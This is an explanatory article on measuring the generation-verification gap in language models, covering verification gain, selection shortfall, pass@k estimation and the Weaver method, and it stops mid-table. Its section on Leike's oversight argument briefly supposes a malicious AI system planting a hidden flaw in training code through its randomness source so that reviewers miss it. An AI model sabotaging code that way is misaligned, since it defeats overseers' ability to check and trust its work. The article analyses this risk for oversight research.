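# Defining and measuring the generation-verification gap in language models

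## Producing an answer and checking one

A generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a language model produces correct answers and how well it, or another model, tells correct answers from incorrect ones. For example, a model has to come up with "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but only has to answer yes or no when asked whether Canberra is the capital. Models often do better on the yes-or-no version, and developers rely on this difference when training and running models. Researchers have looked for the gap in mathematics, programming, basketball scores and short stories, though they do not always use the term for the same quantity.

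### One model, two jobs

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In a process called sampling, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is finished. One different token early in the working can lead to a different method or an arithmetic error, so the same question may produce "42" one time and "48" the next. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated samples are essentially the same.

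In *Mind the Gap*, an early attempt to define the gap formally, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled 128 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. They needed varied answers because even a perfect checker cannot improve the result by choosing among identical ones.

The generator is the model that produces the candidate answers. The verifier is the model, program or person that judges whether a candidate is correct without seeing the reference answer. You can use a language model as a verifier, without changing the model, by giving it a prompt that contains the question, a candidate answer and a request for a verdict. Song and colleagues tried several versions. In one, they had the model label an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" and used the probability of "Correct" as a score. In others, the model wrote a justification followed by either a mark from 1 to 10 or a plain verdict.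 They also ran knockout tournaments, in which the model compared answers two at a time.

To score either job an experimenter needs ground truth: a reference answer, or a test such as running a program, that decides what counts as correct. On two standard sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, Song and colleagues gave a response 1 if it ended in the right answer and 0 if it did not. Averaging those marks gives pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over questions. With Q questions, and pᵢ for the chance that one sample on question i is right,

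pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_Q) / Q

The same marks serve to grade the verifier, which is right when it accepts an answer marked 1 or rejects an answer marked 0.

Experimenters often use a language model both to establish ground truth and as the verifier, so the two roles are easy to confuse. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. A matcher is given the reference answer and checks only whether the response agrees with it, while a judge must work out whether the response is correct without a reference. On the hardest MATH problems, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 as a matcher and 0.72 as a judge, on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A "verifier" with the reference answer in its prompt therefore has a much easier task than one without it.

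### Why checking might be easier

Most people have failed to bring a name to mind and then picked it out of a list at once. Psychologists call the first task recall and the second recognition. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compare these tasks to producing and checking answers in language models, and cite theories of memory in which recall and recognition rest on related but partly distinct mechanisms. They add that producing an answer can be harder for a reason specific to models. A model giving a verdict chooses between two words, but to produce an answer it must choose a string of tokens from its whole vocabulary, and it can go wrong at each one.

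In their basketball test, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score of an NBA game from 2013 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted a correct one 80% of the time and rejected an incorrect one 88% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the scores. But suppose two people disagree about a game's score and one of them is right. They would do better to ask the model whether each score is correct than to ask it for the score. It would accept only the correct score about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases.

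Memory is a poor guide to problems whose answers have to be worked out. For those, people usually appeal to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be slow but checking a completed grid takes seconds. Factoring is another example. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication.

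Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, gives the exact version. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds nᵏ + k for an input of length n and some fixed k. NP is the class in which a "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In symbols, a problem L belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time checking relation R such that

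w is a "yes" instance of L ⇔ there is some y, of length at most |w|ᵏ, for which R(w, y) holds

Here w is the puzzle and y the completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP. As of late November 2026, it was still an open question whether every problem that can be checked fast can also be solved fast. Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Davidson and colleagues write that solving is "provably" harder than checking for many problems, which claims more than has been proved. The closest result is VP ≠ VNP, which concerns an algebraic analogue of the question. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of it on the same day in November 2026.

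A proof that P ≠ NP would not show whether a given language model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Cook's definition concerns the longest running time over all inputs of a given length, and how it grows as that length increases without limit, while a benchmark contains a few hundred or a few thousand particular questions of modest size. Cook points out that even if P ≠ NP, every problem in NP might have a fast method that works on "most" inputs. The theory also concerns the best possible algorithm, whereas a trained model runs whatever procedure its training produced, so a ten-line checking program may exist without the model computing anything like it.

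The analogy with NP also has a selection effect, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. It therefore can't show that checking is easy in general. For example, writing a program that halts is trivial, but Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, propose solutions to problems, criticise them and try again. One task was graph colouring, which means assigning colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points share one. Finding a colouring is a classic hard problem, but checking one only requires looking at each connection in turn. Across almost all the tasks, this loop made the results worse, in large part because the model kept rejecting valid solutions.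 Results improved substantially when an ordinary program did the checking. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the complexity of a task should be largely irrelevant to a language model's performance, especially if the model is doing something like approximate retrieval from its training data.

Describing language models as retrieval systems is hard to defend now that GPT-4 is several generations old and newer systems have proved VP ≠ VNP. But a check that is easy in principle may still be hard for a model, so its difficulty for the model has to be measured. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had human annotators mark each step in three models' solutions to difficult, open-ended mathematics problems, then had each model judge its own steps. The share of steps a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly. This is decent evidence for a gap, but it is a weaker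 test than it looks. A model that approved every step would match the share it had written correctly, and a model that wrote mostly wrong steps could beat that share by rejecting everything.

### Factual, computational and aesthetic tasks

Davidson and colleagues sort the tasks with reported gaps into three kinds, based on what the verifier checks, how cleanly researchers can score the result, and how easily they can trace the ability to particular training data.

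In factual tasks, such as those about capital cities and basketball scores, producing an answer takes recall and checking one takes recognition. Each question has a definite right answer. In principle, a researcher can find the training sentences from which the model learned that answer, or add invented ones, as Davidson and colleagues did to observe how recall and recognition develop.

The P and NP analogy applies to computational tasks such as mathematics, code, and puzzles. Ground truth is just as clear for these tasks, but the skill seems to draw on a large, scattered set of training examples, so nobody can identify the documents from which a model learned to check a proof.

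Aesthetic tasks also lack a clean ground truth. Plenty of readers can tell that Shakespeare is good without being able to write like him, and something similar seems to hold for models. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had two small open models each write several short stories to the same prompt and pick a favourite by comparing every pair. The favourites beat single-try stories more than half the time even when there were only two to choose from, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. However, the judge was another language model, the stronger GPT-5.2. Human readers provided firmer support after Motwani and colleagues trained the smaller model on its own pairwise preferences. They preferred the trained version's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

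### What depends on the gap

Much current practice relies on the premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) names three methods that depend on it: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (training a model on automatic grades for its answers), best-of-n selection (sampling n answers and keeping the one the verifier scores highest), and test-time scaling (using more computation on each question). Song and colleagues studied models that answer questions, judge their own answers and train on the ones they accept. This can help only if the accepted answers are right more often than the average answer, so the size of the gap limits how much the model can gain. The premise also supports the claim in AI safety that people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, because judging work takes less ability than doing it.

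Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, made that claim in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*: "Evaluation is easier than generation." (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.) In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he limited the claim to "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research. He planned to have AI systems do the research and people judge the results with AI assistance. To support the claim, the essay cites P and NP, spectators who can follow a match they could never play in, and shoppers who can compare smartphones they could never build.

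His most interesting example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet when two committees reviewed the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement does not show that either committee was right.

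Leike lists some exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that the encrypted file shows a dog. He also concedes that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than work done honestly. For example, a malicious system could plant a flaw in training code by manipulating the code's source of randomness, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it.

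The objection from Stechly and colleagues applies whenever a model does part of the checking, as it would in Leike's plan. We can't infer from complexity theory that a particular assistant will accept sound work and reject bad work; we have to measure how well it does. In his later essay *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike is also more cautious about the human part of the checking. He writes that current methods work while people can still read and understand what models produce, and that his team had made little progress on tasks that are both hard and fuzzy. A reader commented that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes and fail to catch them.

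### An invented test

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with a single correct value, and one model answers them by sampling. The questions fall into three groups.

| Group | Questions | Chance that one sample is right | Wrong answers | Expected number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 0.90 | 10% of samples in all | 45 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.40 | scattered over many values | 12 |
| Hard | 20 | 0.05 | one particular wrong answer in 60% of samples, others in 35% | 1 |

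The expected total is 45 + 12 + 1 = 58 right answers out of 100, so pass@1 is 58%. If the samples are independent, the standard deviation is about 3.6 questions, so a single run through the test could easily score 55 or 61. This is one reason experimenters draw many samples per question and average the results.

A different model with a 0.58 chance of answering each question correctly would also have a pass@1 of 58%, but it would pose a very different problem for a verifier. In the invented test, nearly all the easy answers are already right. On a medium question, the correct value appears in two out of five samples, and the wrong values rarely repeat. The hard questions contain a trap, perhaps a natural misreading that always leads to the same wrong number. Ten samples of a hard question would typically include about six copies of that number and usually no correct answer.

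## Three quantities that share one name

Suppose a verifier sees ten sampled answers to each of the 100 questions in the invented test and picks one. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over questions. Here pass@10 is 87.8%, so about 88 questions have at least one correct answer among the ten. Selection accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly after a verifier or rule chooses one of the samples. If the verifier picks a correct answer on 70 questions, its selection accuracy is 70%, compared with 58% for a single sample.

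Under one published definition, the generation-verification gap here is 12 points, because checking raised accuracy from 58% to 70%. Under another, it is 17.8 points, because a perfect verifier would have reached 87.8%. Under a third, the gap can't be calculated without a separate test in which the model judges candidate answers that the experimenter supplies. In this report, these three quantities are called the verification gain, the selection shortfall and the two-test difference, respectively.

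### What checking adds

Verification gain is selection accuracy minus pass@1. Song and colleagues wrote it in a form that covers many ways of using a verifier:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, and f(y | x) is the probability that it gives answer y to question x. The true mark for that answer is u(x, y), which is 1 or 0 in their mathematics experiments. J(f) is the average true mark over all questions and over the answers f might give to each, so with those marks it equals pass@1. The letter g stands for the verifier, and û_g(x, y) is the score it gives an answer without knowing the true mark. The function w turns each score into a weight of zero or more. Finally, f[w(û_g)] is what the generator's distribution becomes when each answer counts in proportion to its weight:

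f[w(û_g)](y | x) = f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)) / W(x)

W(x) is the average weight of f's answers to question x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the simplest case, an answer gets weight 1 if its score reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. The new distribution then picks at random among the accepted answers, and the gain is their accuracy minus the accuracy of all the answers. Song and colleagues also consider the weight exp(s/β) for a score s, which corresponds to a common form of reinforcement learning. This weight keeps every answer but favours those with high scores, and a smaller β makes the preference stronger. The gap also depends on w, although the notation gap(f, g) includes only the two models, so moving the threshold can change the gap even when neither model changes.

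The paper's example uses one question and five sampled answers. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysat for 50 minutes, so she earned $10. The sampled answers are $10, $10, $6, $10 and $8, which gives an accuracy of 60%. The verifier accepts the first, second and fifth. It wrongly rejects the fourth, which starts by working out the pay per minute, and wrongly accepts the fifth, which includes a $2 bonus that the question doesn't mention. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, a gain of 6.7 percentage points.

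Even a verifier this poor helps, because it only has to favour correct answers slightly. On any one question, the gain equals the covariance between an answer's weight and its true mark, divided by the average weight. In the babysitting example, the covariance is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.04, and dividing it by the average weight of 0.6 gives the same 6.7 points. Song and colleagues note that if weight and true mark are positively correlated on every question, the gap must be positive.

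A gain in points is hard to compare between strong and weak generators. A generator that is already right 99% of the time leaves room for a gain of only one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap as well, which divides each question's gain by that question's remaining room for improvement:

gap_rel(f, g) = average over x of [ (a′(x) − a(x)) / (u_max − a(x)) ]

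In this formula, a(x) is the generator's average mark on question x, a′(x) is the average after weighting, and u_max is the highest possible mark. The babysitting example has a relative gap of 0.067 / 0.4, or 16.7%.

The relative gap can be very different from the plain gap because the division happens before the averaging. Suppose the verifier that got 70 questions right in the invented test did so as follows.

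| Group | Questions | Expected right, one sample | Expected right after selection | Gain | Share of each question's room recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 45 | 48 | 3 | 60% |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | 21 | 9 | 50% |
| Hard | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 100 | 58 | 70 | 12 | 45% |

The relative gap is 45%, although the verifier recovered only 12 of the 42 questions (29%) that a single sample gets wrong. The easy questions account for a quarter of the gain but two-thirds of the relative gap, because a small improvement produces a large ratio when a question has little room for improvement. The ratio is undefined for questions that the generator always gets right, so anyone who computes it needs a rule for handling them.

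Song and colleagues deliberately left training out of both versions, because a model retrained on its accepted answers might score higher just by learning the output format a benchmark requires. Measuring the gap before retraining separates the verifier's contribution from the effect of retraining.

### What checking leaves behind

Selection shortfall is pass@k minus selection accuracy. It is the definition that Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use for the "generation-verification gap", although they cite Song and colleagues for the idea. They have in mind a model that produces a correct answer somewhere among its samples and a verifier that fails to find it. The shortfall can't be negative, since a verifier can't choose a correct answer that isn't there. (A system that read the samples and wrote a new answer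 of its own could do better than pass@k, but it would no longer be selecting.)

In the babysitting example, at least one of the five answers is correct, so pass@5 is 100%. Picking among the accepted answers succeeds 66.7% of the time. The shortfall is therefore 33.3 points, five times the gain computed from the same five answers and verdicts.

The two quantities are tied together, because selection accuracy cancels when they are added:

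(selection accuracy − pass@1) + (pass@k − selection accuracy) = pass@k − pass@1

For the babysitting question this is 6.7 + 33.3 = 40 points, and for the invented test it is 12 + 17.8 = 29.8. The verifier doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so with the samples fixed, a better verifier increases the gain and reduces the shortfall by the same amount. If the verifier in the invented test got 80 questions right instead of 70, the gain would be 22 points and the shortfall 7.8.

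A large "generation-verification gap" is therefore good under Song's definition, which measures the gain from using a verifier, and bad under Saad-Falcon and colleagues', which measures the remaining shortfall. Saad-Falcon and colleagues try to shrink their gap, and each point they remove from it adds a point to Song's. The gain is useful for deciding whether a particular verifier is worth running, and the shortfall for estimating how much a better one might still add.

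The trade-off is exact only for a fixed set of samples. Drawing more samples raises pass@k, which can increase both the gain and the shortfall. Switching to a generator that always gives the same answer makes both zero.

### Weaver on a hard science test

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report enough figures to compute both quantities for several verifiers on the same samples. They used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to generate 100 answers to each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. The first column of numbers below is theirs, and the other two follow by subtraction.

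| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy (%) | Verification gain (points) | Selection shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 42.9 | 0 | 38.1 |
| Average score from ten reward models | 41.3 | −1.6 | 39.7 |
| Self-verification | 43.1 | 0.2 | 37.9 |
| Majority voting | 47.4 | 4.5 | 33.6 |
| Highest-ranked single reward model | 49.7 | 6.8 | 31.3 |
| Weaver | 72.1 | 29.2 | 8.9 |
| Perfect verifier (pass@100) | 81.0 | 38.1 | 0 |

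Reward models are language models trained to score how good a response is. Majority voting uses no verifier and picks the most common answer among the samples. Every row adds up to 38.1 points, the distance from pass@1 to pass@100. Self-verification closed almost none of that distance, majority voting closed 12%, and Weaver closed 77%. The averaged reward models did slightly worse than taking the first answer, so their gain is negative. Another table in the same paper gives 44.9% for majority voting, which would cut its gain to 2.0 points, so the smaller differences in the table aren't very reliable.

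Saad-Falcon and colleagues propose Weaver, a method that combines 33 verifiers, including reward models and ordinary language models prompted to judge answers. None is reliable alone, and a plain average lets the bad ones overwhelm the good ones. Weighting each verifier by its accuracy would be better, but measuring accuracy normally requires many answers whose correctness is already known.

Weaver gets around this by looking at how often the verifiers agree. It first rescales all the scores to run from 0 to 1, turns each into an accept or a reject, and drops verifiers that accept nearly everything or nearly nothing. (The exact rule depends on how common correct answers are.) Let π be the share of answers that are correct, aᵢ the share of correct answers that verifier i accepts, and bᵢ the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. If the verifiers make their errors independently of each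 other, then

P(i accepts) = π aᵢ + (1 − π) bᵢ

P(i and j both accept) = π aᵢ aⱼ + (1 − π) bᵢ bⱼ

We can calculate the left-hand sides without knowing which answers are correct. Weaver estimates π using known answers to about 1% of the test questions, then searches for the values of a and b that best fit all the equations.

For example, suppose half the answers are correct and two equally good verifiers each accept half of all answers. If they were guessing, both would accept the same answer 25% of the time. If both instead accept the same answer 34% of the time, the equations imply that each accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. Accepting 20% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones would fit just as well, so the method also has to assume that most of the verifiers are better than chance.

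Weaver then combines the verdicts on each answer using Bayes' rule. If a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by four, and its rejection divides them by four. If it accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, its acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Weaver picks the answer with the highest resulting probability.

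Weaver's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make independent errors. If two reward models both give long answers higher scores, they will agree more often than chance, and Weaver will treat that agreement as evidence of accuracy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers share biases on hard questions. Filtering the verifiers beforehand also matters a great deal. When they kept all 33 verifiers on GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell to 52.0%, a gain of about 9 points instead of 29. With careful filtering, a group of weak verifiers can close most of the shortfall on this test.

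Comparing shortfalls between generators is riskier than comparing them between verifiers. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and smaller verifiers, the GPQA figures are 28.3% for a single sample, 47.1% for Weaver and 95.2% for pass@100. The shortfall is 48.1 points, more than five times the larger model's, partly because the smaller model's pass@100 is higher. On a multiple-choice test, a model can raise its pass@100 by spreading its guesses over all the options. In an appendix, Saad-Falcon and colleagues also use "generation-verification gap" for the full difference between pass@1 and pass@K, which is the sum of the gain and the shortfall and doesn't involve a verifier.

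### A gain measured in uncertainty

In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) compare a model's answers before and after selection, as Song and colleagues do, but they measure uncertainty rather than correctness. Uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a response, so a more probable response has lower uncertainty.

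They compute the gap as follows. For each question the model samples one response, and the average uncertainty of these is the solver uncertainty, U_s. The model also samples N responses to the question and scores each from 0 to 1. Software discards those below a threshold and keeps the remaining response with the lowest uncertainty per token. The average uncertainty of the kept responses is the verifier uncertainty, U_v. The solver-verifier gap is

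G = U_s − U_v

Since low uncertainty counts as good, a positive G means that selection helped. G has the same form as a verification gain, with uncertainty in place of accuracy. Sun and colleagues say in a footnote that the concept builds directly on Song's. They switched to uncertainty because it can be computed without reference answers, which many datasets lack.

With this change, G can be large even when selection lowers accuracy, as the hard questions in the invented test show. If we treat each final value as a whole response, the trap answer has a probability of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.51 (using natural logarithms), and the correct answer has a probability of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 3.00. If the other wrong answers also have probabilities of 0.05 each, the average uncertainty of a single sample is about 1.50. When the verifier accepts everything, choosing the least uncertain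 of ten samples nearly always yields the trap, so G is about 1.0, but accuracy falls from 5% to almost zero.

The selection rule also biases G towards positive values, because it picks the response with the lowest uncertainty per token and G is then calculated using that response's uncertainty. For responses of equal length, G would be positive on average even if the verifier scored them at random.

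Sun and colleagues show that solver uncertainty usually falls as accuracy rises. They trained four small models on the models' own selected answers and correlated the two measures for each combination of model, dataset and scoring method. Of the 24 correlations, 22 were between −0.67 and −0.99. The other two were slightly positive, both for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on the MATH problems, where uncertainty and accuracy eventually fell together. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model was learning from confident wrong answers. Before training, they also measured accuracy directly, and the selected answers were more accurate than single samples for every model and task. This improvement is an ordinary verification gain, and it is better evidence for a gap than G is.

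They designed G to describe how self-training slows down. In their model, the gap drives improvement and shrinks as improvement proceeds, so both uncertainties level off exponentially. They also found that training raised pass@k for small k but slightly lowered it for large k, because the answers had become less varied. This narrowed the distance between pass@1 and pass@k at large k, leaving less for any verifier to recover.

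### Two separate tests

The two-test difference compares how often a model answers questions correctly with how often it correctly judges candidates that somebody else has chosen. Davidson and colleagues define the two scores for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Let y* be the correct answer, ỹ a plausible incorrect one, and α the probability that the candidate shown to the model is incorrect. Then

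U_G = average of P(the model answers y*)

U_V = average of [ (1 − α) · P(the model accepts y*) + α · P(the model rejects ỹ) ]

U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

U_G is the same as pass@1, and U_V is the share of verdicts that are correct. The last line subtracts the accuracy of always giving the same verdict. If 90% of the candidates are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time without distinguishing correct candidates from incorrect ones, so only accuracy above 90% shows an ability to verify.

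On the 2013 basketball scores, GPT 5.4 answered correctly 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates, U_V is 0.84 and U_V′ is 0.34. With the same rates but only one incorrect candidate in ten, U_V drops to 0.81 and U_V′ to −0.09, so a user would do better to assume that every score is correct than to rely on the model's verdicts.

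Davidson and colleagues use U_G and U_V′ side by side to describe the gap. Subtracting U_G from U_V′ would be misleading because, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates, U_V′ can't exceed 0.5, so a model that made no mistakes on either test would get a difference of −0.5. In the basketball example, the same verdicts can give three different gaps. Subtracting U_G from U_V gives 34 points, and subtracting it from U_V′ gives −16. Dividing U_V′ by its maximum of 0.5 puts it on a scale from chance to perfection and gives 0.68, for a gap of 18 points. The last seems the fairest, since guessing inflates U_V but hardly affects U_G.

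The choice of incorrect candidates also matters. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model can rule out "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". In a verification gain or selection shortfall, the incorrect candidates are the generator's own mistakes, which the same model is likely to have trouble ruling out.

A high score on supplied candidates therefore doesn't guarantee a gain. If GPT 5.4 always gave the same score for the same game, there would be nothing to choose between, so its verification gain and selection shortfall would both be zero. Its two-test difference would be unchanged.

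Davidson and colleagues' second definition, for a model that judges its own answers, is the share of its verdicts that are right minus the share of its answers that are right. For single answers, this difference doesn't measure the gain from verification. In the babysitting example, the verifier was right about the first three answers and wrong about the last two, so 60% of its verdicts were right. Because 60% of the answers were also right, the difference is zero, even though filtering by those verdicts raised accuracy by 6.7 points. Accepting all five answers would also have produced 60% correct verdicts, but it would have filtered out nothing.

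### Comparing models with people

In 2023 one group of researchers reported what looks like the opposite of a generation-verification gap. West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models acquire the ability to produce expert-like work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. Their hypothesis for a task t is

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⇒ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

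where g is a score for generation, u is a score for understanding, and ε is some reasonably large margin. In words, if a person and a model produce equally good work, the person should understand it noticeably better.

To test this, they used 13 language datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries, common sense and inference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers to each task, and crowd workers judged whether the answers were acceptable. In another version of each task, the models had to pick the correct answer from several candidates. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but lost to them at picking. Both models did so on 7.

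This doesn't contradict a positive generation-verification gap, which compares a model's two scores with each other, not with people's. Suppose a model writes acceptable answers 90% of the time and picks the right candidate 92% of the time, while people manage 80% and 98%. The model is better at picking than at writing, so its two-test difference is positive. It also beats people at writing and loses to them at picking, as West and colleagues predicted. They hypothesized that people's advantage in judging over producing is larger than the model's, which takes four scores to test instead of two.

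West and colleagues' results on images show that the two notions differ. The systems that matched images to descriptions were more accurate than the systems that generated images, which is the usual direction for a gap. West and colleagues still counted the result as support for their claim, because people were better than the systems at matching and they assumed people would have been worse at producing the images. The generator and the judges were also separate systems, so the result doesn't show that any single model failed to understand its own work.

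The human baseline has a weakness in the language tests too. Crowd workers did the picking task themselves, but the writing score came from their ratings of the datasets' reference answers, which other people had written earlier. The experiment therefore compared one group's writing with another group's judgment, although the hypothesis is about a person who can do both.

West and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to pick the correct summary from a set of alternatives. It was right every time when the wrong summaries were obviously off the subject, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong, while people remained consistently accurate. GPT-4's ability to write summaries was the same throughout, so an experimenter measuring the two-test difference could have reported that it judged far better than it wrote, or far worse, depending on which wrong answers they chose.

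West and colleagues also questioned the models about text they had just written. In one case GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. GPT-4 misread its own story, but it wasn't asked whether an answer was right, so the test measures neither a verification gain nor a shortfall.

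## One sample or many: pass@1 and pass@k

The verification gain is measured from pass@1, and the selection shortfall is measured from pass@k. Pass@k is harder to measure correctly because it depends on which questions the model tends to get wrong as well as on its average score, and because it grows with k. Both complications also affect the shortfall.

### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to sample five answers to every question and count the questions with at least one correct answer, but the result varies a lot from run to run. A steadier method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They sampled 200 programs for each problem, ran tests on every program, and calculated how often a random choice of k programs would include one that worked. If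 c of the n samples for a question are correct, the estimate for that question is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The bottom of the fraction counts all possible groups of k samples, and the top counts the groups in which every answer is wrong. Averaging over the questions gives pass@k.

Ten samples can form C(10, 5) = 252 groups of five. If 2 of the samples are correct, C(8, 5) = 56 of those groups contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group of k includes a correct one and the estimate is 100%.

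Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the observed success rate, gives a result that is too low on average. Here, with p = 0.2 and k = 5, the formula gives 67.2%. The bias is clear if we take ten samples with one correct answer and set k to 10. The ten samples include a correct answer, so the result should be 100%, but the formula gives 65.1%. This happens because the formula is for drawing samples with replacement, where the same wrong answer can come up several times.

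The formula also requires n to be the number of complete, independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) warns against using the number of tests run on a single program instead. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests has failed, but setting n = 10, c = 4 and k = 5 gives a pass@5 of 97.6%.

### Why the spread of difficulty matters

If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, its chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For the invented test and ten samples, this gives:

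| Group | Questions | Chance that one sample is right | Chance of at least one right in ten | Expected questions with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 0.90 | over 99.99% | 50.0 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.40 | 99.4% | 29.8 |
| Hard | 20 | 0.05 | 40.1% | 8.0 |
| All | 100 | 0.58 on average | | 87.8 |

Pass@10 is 87.8%. Applying the average pass@1 of 58% to every question would overestimate it as 1 − 0.42¹⁰, or 99.98%. A verifier that gets 70 questions right would then appear to fall short by 30 points instead of 17.8. Almost all of the error comes from the hard questions, where ten tries usually fail, while extra tries on easy questions add little.

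Success rates vary even more between problems in real tests. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that a Codex model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten samples, the model would almost certainly solve the easiest problem, but it would solve the hardest only about 5% of the time.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what this does to the whole curve. They used answers to 128 MATH problems from Pythia, a family of small open models. On each problem, the chance of failing every time fell exponentially as k rose. The average over problems improved much more slowly, following a power law:

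−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. A few problems with tiny success rates cause the slowdown. If D(p) describes how common each success rate p is among the questions, then

pass@k = 1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ D(p) dp

Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so pass@1 is 50%. The integral is then 1/(k + 1), and ten samples leave 9.1% of questions unsolved. If every question instead had a success rate of 0.5, ten samples would leave only 0.1% unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that for large k, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if D(p) behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ near zero.

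At large k, pass@k depends mostly on the questions the experimenter has the least data on. For example, a question with a success rate of 0.001 has an 82% chance of producing no correct answer in 200 samples, in which case it looks the same as a question the model can never solve.

### A shortfall needs its k

Pass@k can't fall as k rises, because another wrong answer doesn't remove a correct one. Selection accuracy can fall, and in practice it often levels off. The best-known demonstration is *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), in which Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 128 MATH problems 10,000 times each. Pass@k, which the paper calls coverage, rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. The paper also tested choosing answers by majority vote, by a reward model's score, and by a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the accuracy of the method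 that improved most rose from 40.50% to 41.41%, so the gap between coverage and its accuracy grew from 42.4 points to 57.0.

Majority voting selects the most common answer, so it misses a correct answer that is rare. With a verifier that judges each answer separately, every extra sample is another chance to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a verifier for the invented test accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, and software picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all the answers if the verifier accepts none.

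| Samples per question | Pass@k (%) | Selection accuracy (%) | Verification gain (points) | Selection shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 82.2 | 77.0 | 19.0 | 5.2 |
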